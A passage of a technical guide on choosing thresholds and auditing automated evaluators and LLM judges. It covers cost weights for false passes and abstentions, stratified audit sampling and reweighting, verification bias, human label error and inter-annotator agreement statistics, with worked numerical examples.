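The weights can also be set in money, and accounting records sometimes supply some of the figures. Gupta cites North American industry averages of $17.19 for a support ticket handled by phone and $37.52 for one handled in person. These averages help to estimate the cost of human handling, but not the cost of a wrong route, which depends on the delay and rework that follow. Gupta calls the ratio of 5 to 1 illustrative.

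Harm is harder to express in minutes or money. Franc and colleagues note that a cost of rejection is difficult to state when its units differ from those of the cost of an error. One way around this is to ask the person responsible how many items they would be willing to review to prevent one false pass. If they say 20, then b/a is 20, and each pass should have at most a 5% chance of being false. Also asking about 5, 50 and 500 reviews helps show whether they mean it. If they say "any number", no finite b/a fits their preference, and a limit on the error rate describes it better.

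If nobody reviews the undecided items in a benchmark, abstentions create no extra work, but they leave gaps in the results and can distort a comparison if one system has more undecided items than another. The weight on an abstention should reflect what happens to the item afterwards. For example, if a benchmark counts undecided items as failures, an abstention on a good output should get about the same weight as a false fail.

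Review by people also leaves some errors in place. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes this in an objective for software that reads invoices, bank statements and similar documents. For a confidence threshold t, the objective is the expected value of

- the loss from an error, if the system accepts its own reading of the document;
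- the loss remaining after review plus λ times the cost of the review, if the document goes to a person.

The factor λ converts review effort into the same units as losses. Using a simplified version, Lonkar derives that review is worthwhile when the probability of a correct reading is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the effort of the review and L is the loss from an error. For an evaluator's passes, this raises Chow's limit from a/b to a/b + r. If a review takes 3 minutes, a false pass loses 60 minutes and reviewers leave an error in 2% of cases, the limit rises from 5% to 7%. When reviewers are less reliable, it makes sense to accept more of the doubtful passes, because reviewing them removes fewer errors.

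Lonkar adds two kinds of constraint. Critical errors, such as a payment with the wrong sign, must stay below fixed limits, and the share of documents sent to people can't exceed what the reviewers can handle. The second constraint could change the choice in the example audit. If reviewers had time for only 100 of the 200 items, τ = 0.7 would be ruled out because it leaves 120 undecided. The best remaining choice would be τ = 0.5, at 456 minutes instead of 432. Lonkar's proposal is theoretical and reports no data from documents, reviewers or a working system. It supports the logic of such an objective but gives no evidence that the objective selects good thresholds in practice.

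### Other things to optimise

Many evaluations avoid prices by maximising F1, which combines precision (one minus the false-pass share) with recall, the fraction of human-passed items that the evaluator passes. With no abstentions,

F1 = 2 · correct passes / (2 · correct passes + false passes + false fails).

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) used this target for a judge in *ObjexMT*, which tested whether language models could read a conversation in which a user gradually steers a chatbot towards something harmful, and state the user's real aim in one sentence. The judge scored each answer's similarity to the known aim from 0 to 1. Two experts labelled 300 answers, and Kim and colleagues used these labels to test every cut-off between right and wrong, in steps of 0.01. The highest F1 was 0.891, at a cut-off of 0.66, with precision of 0.824 and recall of 0.970.

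At this cut-off, the judge rarely rejected a good answer, but 17.6% of the answers it accepted were wrong according to the experts (the false-pass share). Recall divided by precision is 1.18, so on the labelled sample the judge passed about 18% more answers than the experts did. Kim and colleagues then applied the cut-off to 2,817 conversations for each of six models. If the same pattern held there, the accuracies they report, from 47% to 61%, are somewhat too high. The judge fares very differently under J than under F1, because a false-pass share of 17.6% would by itself contribute 1.76 to J, more than three times the score for total abstention.

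The reason is that the F1 formula gives false passes and false fails equal weight and leaves out correctly failed items. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if scores are calibrated probabilities, the cut-off that maximizes F1 equals half the maximum F1. The cut-off is therefore at most 0.5, and unless F1 is perfect, the rule passes some items that are more likely to be bad than good. (The 0.66 in *ObjexMT* doesn't contradict this, since the judge's similarity score is not a calibrated probability.) If the scores carry no information, the best policy for F1 is to pass everything. J with Rostane's weights has the opposite extreme, where the evaluator decides nothing. F1 is a reasonable choice when both kinds of error matter about equally, but a poor one for an evaluator whose passes people will trust.

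Another option is to multiply risk by coverage, which gives the number of wrong verdicts divided by the total number of items, including undecided ones. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this generalised risk. In the example audit it is 4% at τ = 0.3, 2.5% at τ = 0.5 and 1% at τ = 0.7.

Traub and colleagues use generalised risk to compare confidence scores over all thresholds at once. They show that a few confident errors can dominate the usual summary, the area under the risk-coverage curve. With 200 items, one error among the ten most confident verdicts gives a risk of 10% at that point on the curve, but a generalised risk of only 0.5%. They propose AUGRC instead, the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, which equals the average rate of undetected errors. Switching to it changed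 the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, a method had ranked first on the usual area although it was less accurate than its rival and worse at ordering its errors. The rival had been marked down for confident errors on photographs with ambiguous or incorrect labels.

Their argument concerns averages over thresholds. For a single threshold, they consider ordinary risk informative because it measures how often an accepted verdict is wrong. But J has a similar weakness at low coverage, where its denominators are small and one doubtful human label can change the result a lot. Generalised risk does not have this weakness, but it can't select a threshold on its own because it is lowest when the evaluator decides nothing. Adding a penalty for each abstention turns it into the cost per item from above,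 with equal weights for false passes and false fails.

Another option is to set a limit on the error and maximise coverage within it, which avoids having to choose a weight for abstentions. In the example audit, a limit of 5% on the false-pass share gives τ = 0.3, a limit of 3% gives τ = 0.5 and a limit of 2% gives τ = 0.7. Franc and colleagues proved that, with known probabilities, limiting the risk, requiring a minimum coverage and assigning a loss to rejections all lead to the same kind of rule: accept an item if its expected loss is below some cut-off, with possible randomisation exactly at the cut-off. The choice between them therefore depends on which number people can state most sensibly. An observed rate below the limit in a small audit doesn't establish that the true rate is below it, which is why Badshah and colleagues set their judge's threshold so that the limit holds with a stated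 confidence.

### Whether to use a weighted sum at all

A weighted sum always returns an answer, whereas a limit may be impossible to meet. A 2% limit on risk would exclude all three thresholds in the example audit, and the user would have to relax the limit or abandon the evaluator. A weighted sum can also distinguish between two settings that both satisfy a limit. It makes the priorities explicit too, so a reader who disagrees with the weights of 10, 2 and 0.5 can recalculate the result if the counts are reported.

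Its main weakness is that good performance on one term can compensate for bad performance on another. Lonkar proves this for any weighted average of scores. For example, with three equally weighted scores, a system that scores 0 on a critical one and 1 on the other two averages 0.67, which beats a system that scores 0.6 on all three. A large weight on the critical score makes this less likely but can't rule it out. In the example audit, equal weights select the threshold with the highest false-pass share, because its extra coverage outweighs the extra errors.

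In Rostane's form of the sum, the weights also have no fixed meaning for individual mistakes. Using penalties per item solves this second problem but not the first, because keeping the expected total low can still allow a false-pass rate that some users would reject.

Lonkar recommends applying the limits first and using a weighted score only to rank the options that meet them. This order makes sense for an evaluator too. In the example audit, only τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.7 meet a limit of 3% on the false-pass share, and the weights in minutes then favour τ = 0.7. If no setting meets the limit, the evaluator isn't good enough for the purpose, and a weighted sum would have hidden that.

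### Reporting how much depends on the weights

Lonkar also asks evaluators to publish their weights before the test and to try plausible alternatives. A table of counts for each threshold (passes, false passes, fails, false fails and undecided items) is the most useful thing to publish with the weights, because it lets anyone calculate J or a cost per item under their own weights.

The next step is to find the weights at which the choice changes. The table does this for the example audit. It keeps the weights or prices for false passes and other errors at their earlier values and varies only the one for abstaining:

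| Best setting | Weight on lost coverage in J | Price per abstention | The same price as review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided on everything | below 0.54 | below 0.15 | below 0.9 minutes |
| τ = 0.7 | 0.54 to 1.61 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 0.9 to 4.2 minutes |
| τ = 0.5 | 1.61 to 2.32 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 4.2 to 6.6 minutes |
| τ = 0.3 | above 2.32 | above 1.10 | above 6.6 minutes |

Rostane's weight of 0.5 lies just below the first boundary for J. If 0.5 is instead treated as a penalty per abstention, it lies well inside the range for τ = 0.7. The column in minutes is the easiest to discuss with reviewers. A team that expects reviews to take 2 to 4 minutes doesn't need a more precise estimate, because every value in that range leads to the same threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar boundary,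 the review cost below which handing uncertain cases to people lowers the total cost.

Gupta tested every combination of four prices for human sorting and four for a wrong route. The selected threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 across the 16 combinations, except in one where the two prices were equal and the best policy was to route everything. The threshold depended only on the ratio of the prices, so it was 0.71 for prices of 0.5 and 5, 1 and 10, and 2 and 20. On new tickets, the selected policy was cheaper than both routing everything and sending everything to people in 14 of the 16 cases. In another case, with prices of 1.5 and 2, it was 0.2% more expensive than the cheaper of those two. The benefit of abstaining therefore held at most of the prices tested, although the selected threshold varied widely.

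A sensitivity analysis should use different labels to choose the threshold and to measure the loss. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests a range of weights, choosing each threshold on four-fifths of the data and calculating its loss on the remaining fifth. The guide assigns an error a loss of 1, and answering everything gives an average loss of 0.306 per item. Its best methods reduce the loss by at most 0.028 per item compared with a single threshold. If the thresholds had been chosen on the same items used to measure the loss, chance alone could have produced part of a difference that small.

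Even a correctly calculated boundary can be very uncertain. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that vote over four calls to a language model and abstain when no candidate wins outright. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, reduced one judge's rate of wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points but raised its abstention rate by 14.7. If a wrong decision has weight 1 and an abstention has weight c, the average loss changes by −0.128 + 0.147c. By this estimate, the lower temperature is better when c is below 0.872. The paper's confidence band, which covers every c from 0 to 1 at once, supports the lower temperature only when c is below 0.165. Between 0.165 and 0.872, the estimate favours the lower temperature, but the data can't confirm that it is better.

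The same applies to a tuned threshold, because large weights magnify the effect of individual labels. In the example audit, one of the false passes at τ = 0.5 has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. If the annotator had passed that item, J at τ = 0.5 would have been 0.469 instead of 0.628. The best threshold would then have been 0.5 instead of 0.7, with a score below that of total abstention.

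## Drawing the audit sample and weighting it back

If one label can change which threshold is chosen, the choice of items to label matters. A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection, so it finds few rare errors. After tuning, the SpatialBench-UC checker passed 830 of its 2,400 images, failed 116 and left 1,454 undecided, or about 35%, 5% and 61% averaged over the three generators. A random sample of 200 would contain about 69 passes, 10 fails and 121 undecided images. If 2% of the passes were false, the auditor could expect to find one or two false passes and would have about a one-in-four chance of finding none. More than half of the labels would go to undecided images, which count towards neither error rate.

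Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) ran into this shortage in *Governance by Evidence*. They used a language model to find papers on decision trees, a common type of prediction model, and to pick out inputs that privacy law regulates. A reviewer checked 1,000 of 19,405 records, divided between two literature databases in proportion to their size. The model had accepted the extracted inputs as valid in only about 25 of the 1,000, and the reviewer agreed on 76% of those. The researchers correct their main count from 2,329 to 967 by multiplying five rates together, including this 76%. If the reviewer had agreed on one more record, the corrected count would have been about 1,020. The model had accepted inputs in 596 papers altogether, so a sample based on its verdicts could have included 200 of them.

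### Choosing the strata

Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata have to rest on what is known before labelling, so the human label itself can't define them. Four characteristics are usually available:

- the system that produced the item, because the false-pass share depends on how good the system is;
- the type of task, because an evaluator may handle some tasks worse than others;
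- the verdict, because only passes can be false passes;
- the confidence score, because low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often if the score works.

The reason for abstaining also helps in choosing which undecided items to label. In SpatialBench-UC, no setting in Rostane's search decides images with missing objects, so labeling them can't affect the false-pass share or the risk. Some of the images near the boundary are worth labeling, because a smaller margin would turn them into passes or fails.

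### Dividing the labels among the strata

Let N be the number of items in the collection, N_h the number in stratum h, n the total number of labels and H the number of strata. There are three standard ways to set n_h, the number of labels for stratum h:

- equal allocation: n_h = n / H;
- proportional allocation: n_h = n · N_h / N;
- Neyman allocation: n_h = n · N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k, with the sum over all strata.

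S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate p_h, it is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). If every pass in a stratum is correct, S_h = 0, and one label there would give the same estimate as fifty. Neyman allocation therefore assigns more labels to strata that are large, have mixed outcomes, or both.

The formula comes from minimising the variance of the overall estimate,

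Σ (N_h/N)² · S_h² · (1/n_h − 1/N_h).

Choi and colleagues derive both proportional and Neyman allocation from one rule: for a fixed total number of labels, a sum of terms a_h/n_h is smallest when n_h is proportional to √a_h. Setting a_h to (N_h/N)² · S_h² gives Neyman allocation. An error bound that assumes nothing about the spread S_h sets a_h to (N_h/N)², which gives proportional allocation, so this is the cautious choice for someone who knows nothing about where the errors are.

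As an invented example, suppose 130 of the 830 passes have low confidence, and 13 of these are false, along with 4 of the other 700. The false-pass share is then 17/830, or 2.0%. The table shows what 100 labels would achieve. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated share.

| Design | Labels on low / high confidence | Expected false passes found | Standard error (points) |
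|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 16 / 84 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Proportional | 16 / 84 | 2.1 | 1.28 |
| Equal | 50 / 50 | 5.3 | 1.01 |
| Neyman | 43 / 57 | 4.6 | 1.00 |

A simple random sample would need about 162 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 100. Equal allocation is almost as precise here, but only because it happens to be close to the Neyman split.

However, nobody knows S_h before labelling. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried to predict it from an automatic evaluator's scores, using 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from −49.5% to +71.7%. In the worst case, the evaluator had given one group of answers scores close to 1. The predicted spread was therefore tiny, and the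 rule cut the group's labels from 25 to 5, although people had rejected 23% of those answers. High-scoring groups are the worst place to cut labels in an audit of false passes, because even a high threshold lets through bad answers that score close to 1.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation across groups of items with similar scores. On their three datasets of human preferences, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. Using more groups did not always reduce the error. With 100 labels, ten score groups for each of four task types left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each, and five groups gave a smaller error.

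A compromise is to use a rough guess of the spread in each stratum but limit its influence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated a model's accuracy on exam questions and guessed the spread from a smaller model's answers. They added a constant to every guess so that every stratum got some labels. The mean squared error averaged 84% of the error from a simple random sample, compared with 91% for equal or proportional allocation and 83% for Neyman allocation with the true spread. They were estimating an average over the whole collection, so the gain could differ for a false-pass share. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), stratifying helps most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

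An auditor can also learn the spread within each stratum while labelling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses the labels so far to draw a plausible variance for each stratum, then takes the next item from the stratum where another label would reduce the uncertainty most. The analysis needs more care than with a fixed plan, because early labels influence which items are chosen later, and simply pooling all the labels can bias the estimate.

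### Weighting the sample back

A stratified sample does not have the same make-up as the collection. Rostane does not state how many labels each stratum received, but suppose an audit of the tuned checker took equal numbers of passes, fails and undecided images. Two thirds of the audited images would have a verdict, so the audit would show 67% coverage instead of the true 39%. If 2% of passes and 10% of fails were wrong, the audit would show a risk of 6%, the average of the two rates. Passes outnumber fails by seven to one in the whole collection, so the true risk would be about 3.0%.

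These distortions carry over into J. With Rostane's weights, the unweighted rates give 10 · 0.02 + 2 · 0.06 + 0.5 · 0.333 = 0.49, while the true rates give 0.56. Abstaining on everything scores 0.5, so the unweighted rates would wrongly make using the checker look slightly better than abstaining.

The repair is to give each audited item a sampling weight of N_h/n_h, the number of items it stands for. With 67 labels on passes and 67 on fails, each audited pass stands for 830/67 = 12.4 images and each audited fail for 116/67 = 1.7. The error rates in J then become:

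- false-pass share = total weight of the audited passes that people failed / total weight of all audited passes;
- risk = total weight of the decided items on which people disagreed / total weight of all decided items with a clear human label.

The evaluator can run on every item without human labels, so anyone can count its verdicts at each setting and compute J with the exact coverage instead of an estimate. Rostane's formulas for J contain no sampling weights.

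*DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies these weights to a checker of computer-aided designs. Five AI systems wrote programs that draw mechanical parts, and the checker tested whether each part stayed valid when a dimension or another parameter changed. The researchers grouped the records into 40 strata by system, type of edit and the checker's verdict. Two experts labelled 20 records from each stratum, 800 in all, without seeing the verdict or the system's name.

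In the records from the system built on GPT-4.1 mini, the checker's fails made up half of the expert sample but only an estimated 9.6% of the full collection. The weighted risk was 0.5%. All the errors were false fails, which made up 5% of the checker's fails. If that rate was similar for each type of edit, an unweighted count would have put the risk at about 2.5%, five times too high.

Another option is to limit the claim to the sample. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked 135 items for each score, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's output levels. The paper states that its figures describe reliability on that sample, not average agreement over the raw output. Such figures can show whether a judge handles borderline cases, but they can't be used as the terms of J.

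Some rates are correct even without weights. Within one system, the false-pass share at the original setting involves only passes, so sampling extra fails doesn't affect it, as long as every pass from that system had the same chance of selection. The share does need weights if the auditor took more low-confidence passes or pools several systems. Suppose 10% of the prompt-only generator's passes were false, and 1% of the passes from each of BoxDiff and GLIGEN. An audit with equal numbers of passes from each generator would give a false-pass share of 4%. The true share would be 2%, because the prompt-only generator produced only 94 of the 830 passes. Risk and the false-positive rate combine items with different verdicts, so they need weights in almost any stratified design.

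### Verdicts that change after sampling

An item should keep its original weight even if tuning changes its verdict. The weight reflects the item's chance of selection, which depended on its stratum when the sample was drawn. The new verdict determines only which terms of J the item enters.

Before tuning, the checker had passed 859 images, failed 132 and left 1,409 undecided. Suppose an auditor labelled 100, 50 and 50 of these, respectively, so that each audited image represents 8.6 passes, 2.6 fails or 28.2 undecided images. Under the new setting, 4 of the audited passes and 6 of the audited fails become undecided. With their original weights, these ten represent about 50 images, close to the 45 that actually lost their verdicts. Recalculating the weights from the new totals would give each of the 60 audited images now undecided a weight of 1,454/60 = 24.2, and the same ten would represent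 242 images.

Looser settings create the opposite problem, because they can turn an audited undecided image into a pass. If people had failed that image, it counts as 28 false passes, which adds about 3 percentage points to the false-pass share and, through that term alone, 0.32 to J. A false pass among the original passes adds about 1 point. The false-pass share therefore needs weights whenever the search includes settings that decide more items than the original one. A few heavily weighted items can also determine the result of a search, which is a reason to label more of the undecided images near the boundary.

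Survey statisticians call units whose stratum has changed since sampling "stratum jumpers". One statistics package has a function, *smooth.strat.jump*, that flags them by comparing each unit's current stratum with its original one and then smooths their weights. Smoothing limits the influence of a few units with large weights, but it can introduce some bias.

### The same problem in medical testing

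Leaving out the weights causes an error that medical researchers call verification bias. Patients who screen positive are more likely to have the definitive test, often a biopsy, so they are overrepresented in a study of biopsied patients. As the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains, leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity, the fraction of diseased patients that the screening test detects, look too high. It also makes specificity, the fraction of healthy patients that the screening test clears, look too low.

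*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a hypothetical screening of 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% (50/55) and specificity is 58%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients, while each one with an abnormal scan represents only 1.33. Weighting the results accordingly lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%.

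For an evaluator, a diseased patient corresponds to an item that people fail, and a normal scan to a pass. The false-positive rate is one minus sensitivity, so it would appear to be 9% when it is actually 43%. The false-pass share would be 5/40, or 12.5%, with or without weights. A team that mostly audits items its evaluator has failed would make the same mistake and greatly underestimate how many bad items get through.

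The usual medical correction for verification bias, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, assumes that among patients with the same test results, whether a patient has a biopsy is unrelated to whether they have the disease. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, applied it to a prostate cancer study with three screening tests. Of the 221 participants with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and that was because software had found a suspicious lesion, so this patient represents the other 220 poorly. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random share of the negatives. An auditor can satisfy the assumption by drawing items at random within each stratum and having people label every item drawn.

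### Thin cells and unequal weights

Weighting removes the bias but can make an estimate very unstable. In the example with 500 patients, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if 2 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had the disease, and 87% if only 1 did. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. Their summary measure of accuracy was about as precise as in a study of 100 patients who all had that test. The few diseased patients with negative results, each with a large weight, caused most of the variation.

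Rostane's strata are prone to this problem because 200 labels over 36 combinations of generator, relation and verdict average fewer than six per cell, even before any split by confidence. At that rate, each labeled undecided prompt-only image would represent about 28 images, while each labeled prompt-only pass for "left of" would represent about three. GLIGEN had only three fails, so at least one of its four fail cells was empty.

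If a stratum contains items but gets no labels, the weighted total leaves those items out. A stratum with no items needs no labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* includes a proof that the weighted average is unbiased however the labels are divided among the strata, provided that each stratum gets at least one. Estimating the uncertainty takes at least two labels per stratum, except where the auditor has labelled every item. In very small strata the auditor can label everything, as Yang and colleagues planned to do in any stratum with fewer than 20 records. Elsewhere it is better to merge strata before seeing the labels. For example, dropping the spatial relation from Rostane's design would leave nine strata with about 22 labels each.

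Unequal weights can make an estimate less precise even when no cell is thin. A common approximation for the effective number of labels is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is an item's weight. In the hypothetical audit with equal numbers of each verdict, the 134 decided images would be equivalent to about 85 equally weighted ones. The approximation ignores differences in error rates between strata. With the assumed rates of 2% and 10%, a direct calculation for the risk gives about 118. This is still below 134 because the audit used half of its decided labels on fails, which make up an eighth of the verdicts. In the earlier example with low- and high-confidence passes, unequal weights improved the estimate because the extra labels went where the errors were. Strata should therefore differ in how often the evaluator is wrong, not merely in subject.

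### Items that share a prompt

The calculations so far treat items as independent, but in SpatialBench-UC, images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If GLIGEN's four images per prompt were independent and each passed at the overall rate of 51.6%, all four would pass for 7% of prompts and at least one would pass for 95%. Rostane reports that all four passed for 21.5% of prompts and at least one passed for 78.5%.

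This is close to what would happen if each prompt had its own probability of a pass, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation ρ between the pass results of two images from the same prompt would then be about one third. With m images per prompt, the variance of the estimated pass rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 2 for four images. For predicting the pass rate on similar new prompts, GLIGEN's 800 images therefore give about as much precision as 400 independent ones.

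These figures don't measure the correlation that matters for an audit, which is between the evaluator's errors. That correlation could be strong, because a detector that mistakes one kind of object for another will probably do so across prompts and generators. In a random sample of 200 of the 2,400 images, each image shares its prompt with about one other audited image on average, and its pair of objects with about four.

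Yang and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring such groups. Their systems wrote several programs for each design task. In 5,000 draws for each system, they calculated intervals meant to contain the true failure rate 95% of the time. When they treated programs for the same task as independent, the intervals contained the true rate 91.8% of the time on average, and only 86.8% for one system. Intervals that allowed for the grouping contained it 95.3% of the time.

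An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing at most one image per prompt where the strata allow it. In the analysis, the remedy is to treat the whole group as the unit, for example by resampling entire prompts to see how much the estimate varies. Groups also need to stay together when the labels are divided between tuning and validation. Yang and colleagues keep each task and all its programs on the same side of the split. For SpatialBench-UC, the natural unit is the pair of objects. If images of a cat and a chair appeared in both sets, a threshold fitted to the detector's mistakes on cats could look as good in validation as it did in tuning.

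## How human labels limit what the audit can show

Even a well-drawn and correctly weighted sample inherits the mistakes of the people who label it. A person can fail a good output or pass a bad one, where "good" and "bad" mean what a careful panel with plenty of time would conclude. Let s be the true false-pass share, u the probability that a person fails a good output, and v the probability that a person passes a bad one. On average, the audit then shows a false-pass share of

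s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u.

Suppose 1% of the outputs the evaluator passes are bad, and the human auditors catch all of them but wrongly fail 3% of the good ones. The measured false-pass rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.03, or about 4%, and about three in four apparent false passes are labelling mistakes. Even a perfect evaluator would have a measured rate of 3%. Under Rostane's weights, those three percentage points add 0.30 to J, more than half the score for abstaining on everything.

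Raising τ doesn't remove the excess, because most of the remaining passes are good and people still fail 3% of them. Labelling more items doesn't remove it either. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that, for medical tests, a larger study reduces sampling uncertainty but not bias, and that errors in the reference standard are a source of bias.

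If u and v are the same at every confidence level, label errors barely change how thresholds rank by false-pass share. They mainly distort the reported share, which makes a 2% limit almost impossible to meet. But people probably make more mistakes on borderline items, where the evaluator also tends to be unsure. Raising τ then lowers the observed share partly by withholding correct verdicts that people mislabelled, which reduces coverage without reducing actual false passes.

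Solving the formula for s gives (observed share − u) / (1 − u − v), but this correction is very sensitive to u. With an observed share of 4% and v = 0, the true share is 2.0% if u is 2%, 1.0% if u is 3% and zero if u is 4%. To use the correction, an auditor would have to know u to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### When labellers are lenient

Lenient labellers make the false-pass rate look too low. If 5% of passes are bad and labellers miss 40% of those, the audit shows a rate of 3%. If the same labellers also wrongly fail 2% of the good outputs among the passes, the errors nearly cancel and the audit shows 4.9%, close to the true 5%. But about two fifths of the apparent false passes are then good outputs, so a threshold search would partly fit the labellers' mistakes.

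*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) provides data on how much the choice of labeller matters. The gate is a set of automated checks that decides whether a new version of a marketing chatbot is ready for release. Two people labelled 60 test cases, 40 that the gate had passed and 20 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. The published agreement figures imply that one person rejected 6 of the 40 passes and the other rejected 4. The false-pass share in this sample is therefore 15% or 10%, depending on whose labels are used. With a weight of 10, that difference alone changes J by 0.5. A language model that judged the same cases rejected 9 of the 40, which would make the share 22.5%.

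The gate failed 20 answers, 16 of them because the chatbot responded too slowly, which a person reading the answer can't see. So although one person rejected only 6 of the 20 and the other only 2, the rest aren't necessarily false fails. Before counting such disagreements as errors, an auditor has to check that the labellers had the information needed to apply the evaluator's criteria.

### Items that people cannot decide

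Some items have no clear human label. In Rostane's version of J, a pass on an image that the annotator found undecidable raises coverage and lowers the false-pass share, but never counts as an error. J can therefore increase when the checker decides images that a person could not.

In an invented audit of 200 images, the annotator finds 20 undecidable. A strict setting passes 60 images (2 of them wrongly), correctly fails 20, and abstains on the other 120, including all 20 undecidable ones. A loose setting gives the same verdicts but also passes the 20 undecidable images. The table compares Rostane's formulas with three alternatives, and lower scores are better.

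| Treatment of the 20 images | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rostane's formulas | 0.683 | 0.550 |
| Exclude them from every term | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Count a verdict on them as an error | 0.683 | 3.440 |
| Score them as a third class | 0.350 | 0.550 |

The loose setting does better under Rostane's formulas. Its false-pass share is 2/80, compared with 2/60 for the other setting, and its coverage is ten points higher, but all the extra verdicts are on images the annotator could not judge. Excluding these images makes the two settings equal. Counting each verdict on them as an error makes the loose setting far worse, because J then treats an unclear image like a clear failure.

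The last row uses the penalty per item instead of J, so its scores are comparable only with each other. It keeps the earlier penalties of 10 for a false pass, 2 for a false fail and 0.5 for an abstention on a clear item. Abstaining on an undecidable item is correct and carries no penalty, while giving a verdict on one carries a penalty of 2, chosen for this example. This treatment is the most informative of the four because it rewards the evaluator for abstaining where people would too. It also requires choosing another penalty, and if nobody can agree on one, excluding the undecidable items is a reasonable fallback. In that case, the auditor should report how many of the excluded items the evaluator decided.

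Medical researchers have a related problem when the test itself is inconclusive. Shinkins (2013) warns that leaving such results out of a study can give a misleading picture of a test's accuracy and usefulness. In an example from the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, part of a guide to reporting medical studies, researchers counted them as errors, so they treated an indeterminate result as negative if the patient turned out to have appendicitis.

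Rostane's "undecidable" label also covers images where the relation is unclear, such as when two objects are almost level, and images with a missing object, which have failed the prompt. If the dog is missing but the detector mistakes a cushion for it and the checker passes the image, the annotator may well choose "undecidable", and J then omits the false pass. Labelling instructions should tell annotators to fail images with missing objects and to use "undecidable" only when the relation is unclear.

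Forcing every item into pass or fail does not solve the problem of ambiguous items. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that an item can have more than one reasonable rating, and that people and judges may resolve the ambiguity differently when they have to pick one. They suggest letting people select every reasonable answer or choose "Maybe". In their test with five commercial language models as judges of toxic text, the judge chosen by the usual comparison with a single human label performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

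### How often people agree

The simplest evidence of label error is disagreement between people who label the same items. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts the agreement rate for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Maiorano's two evaluators agreed on 50 of 60 cases, or 83.3%. One accepted 80% of the cases and the other 90%. If their choices had been unrelated, both would have accepted 72% of the cases and both would have rejected 2%, so chance agreement is 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.359. This low value reflects their limited agreement on failures, since one rejected 12 cases and the other 6, with only 4 in common.

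The three annotators in *AgentAbstain* were unanimous on 91.5% of their 200 labels, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.865. Unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two, so the table converts *AgentAbstain*'s figures to average agreement between pairs. The table also includes *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), in which three annotators judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks.

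| Labels | Agreement between pairs | Share of the commonest label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain*, whether the agent held back | 94.3% | about 68% | 0.865 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox*, whether the task succeeded | 89.3% | 56% | 0.782 |
| Maiorano, whether the answer was acceptable | 83.3% | 85% | 0.359 |
| *AgentAbstain*, whether a task was well designed | 92.7% | 96% | 0.045 |

The last row shows why kappa falls when one label dominates. The annotators rated about 96% of 100 tasks as well designed, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%. The annotators' actual agreement was only 0.4 points higher. *AgentAbstain* treats this as a known weakness of kappa and also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.921. AC1 assumes much lower chance agreement when labels are lopsided.

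The low kappa is still informative for an audit of false passes, which depends on identifying the bad items. In all 11 disagreements, one annotator called a task flawed and the other two did not, so they agreed that most tasks were fine but not on which ones were flawed. A dominant label doesn't always produce a low kappa. Three other people, who were not authors, later rated 40 more tasks and called 92.5% to 95% of them well designed. They were unanimous on 39, and kappa was 0.866. With labels this lopsided, kappa depends on a handful of items, so the auditor should also report how many items each person failed and how many of those they had in common.

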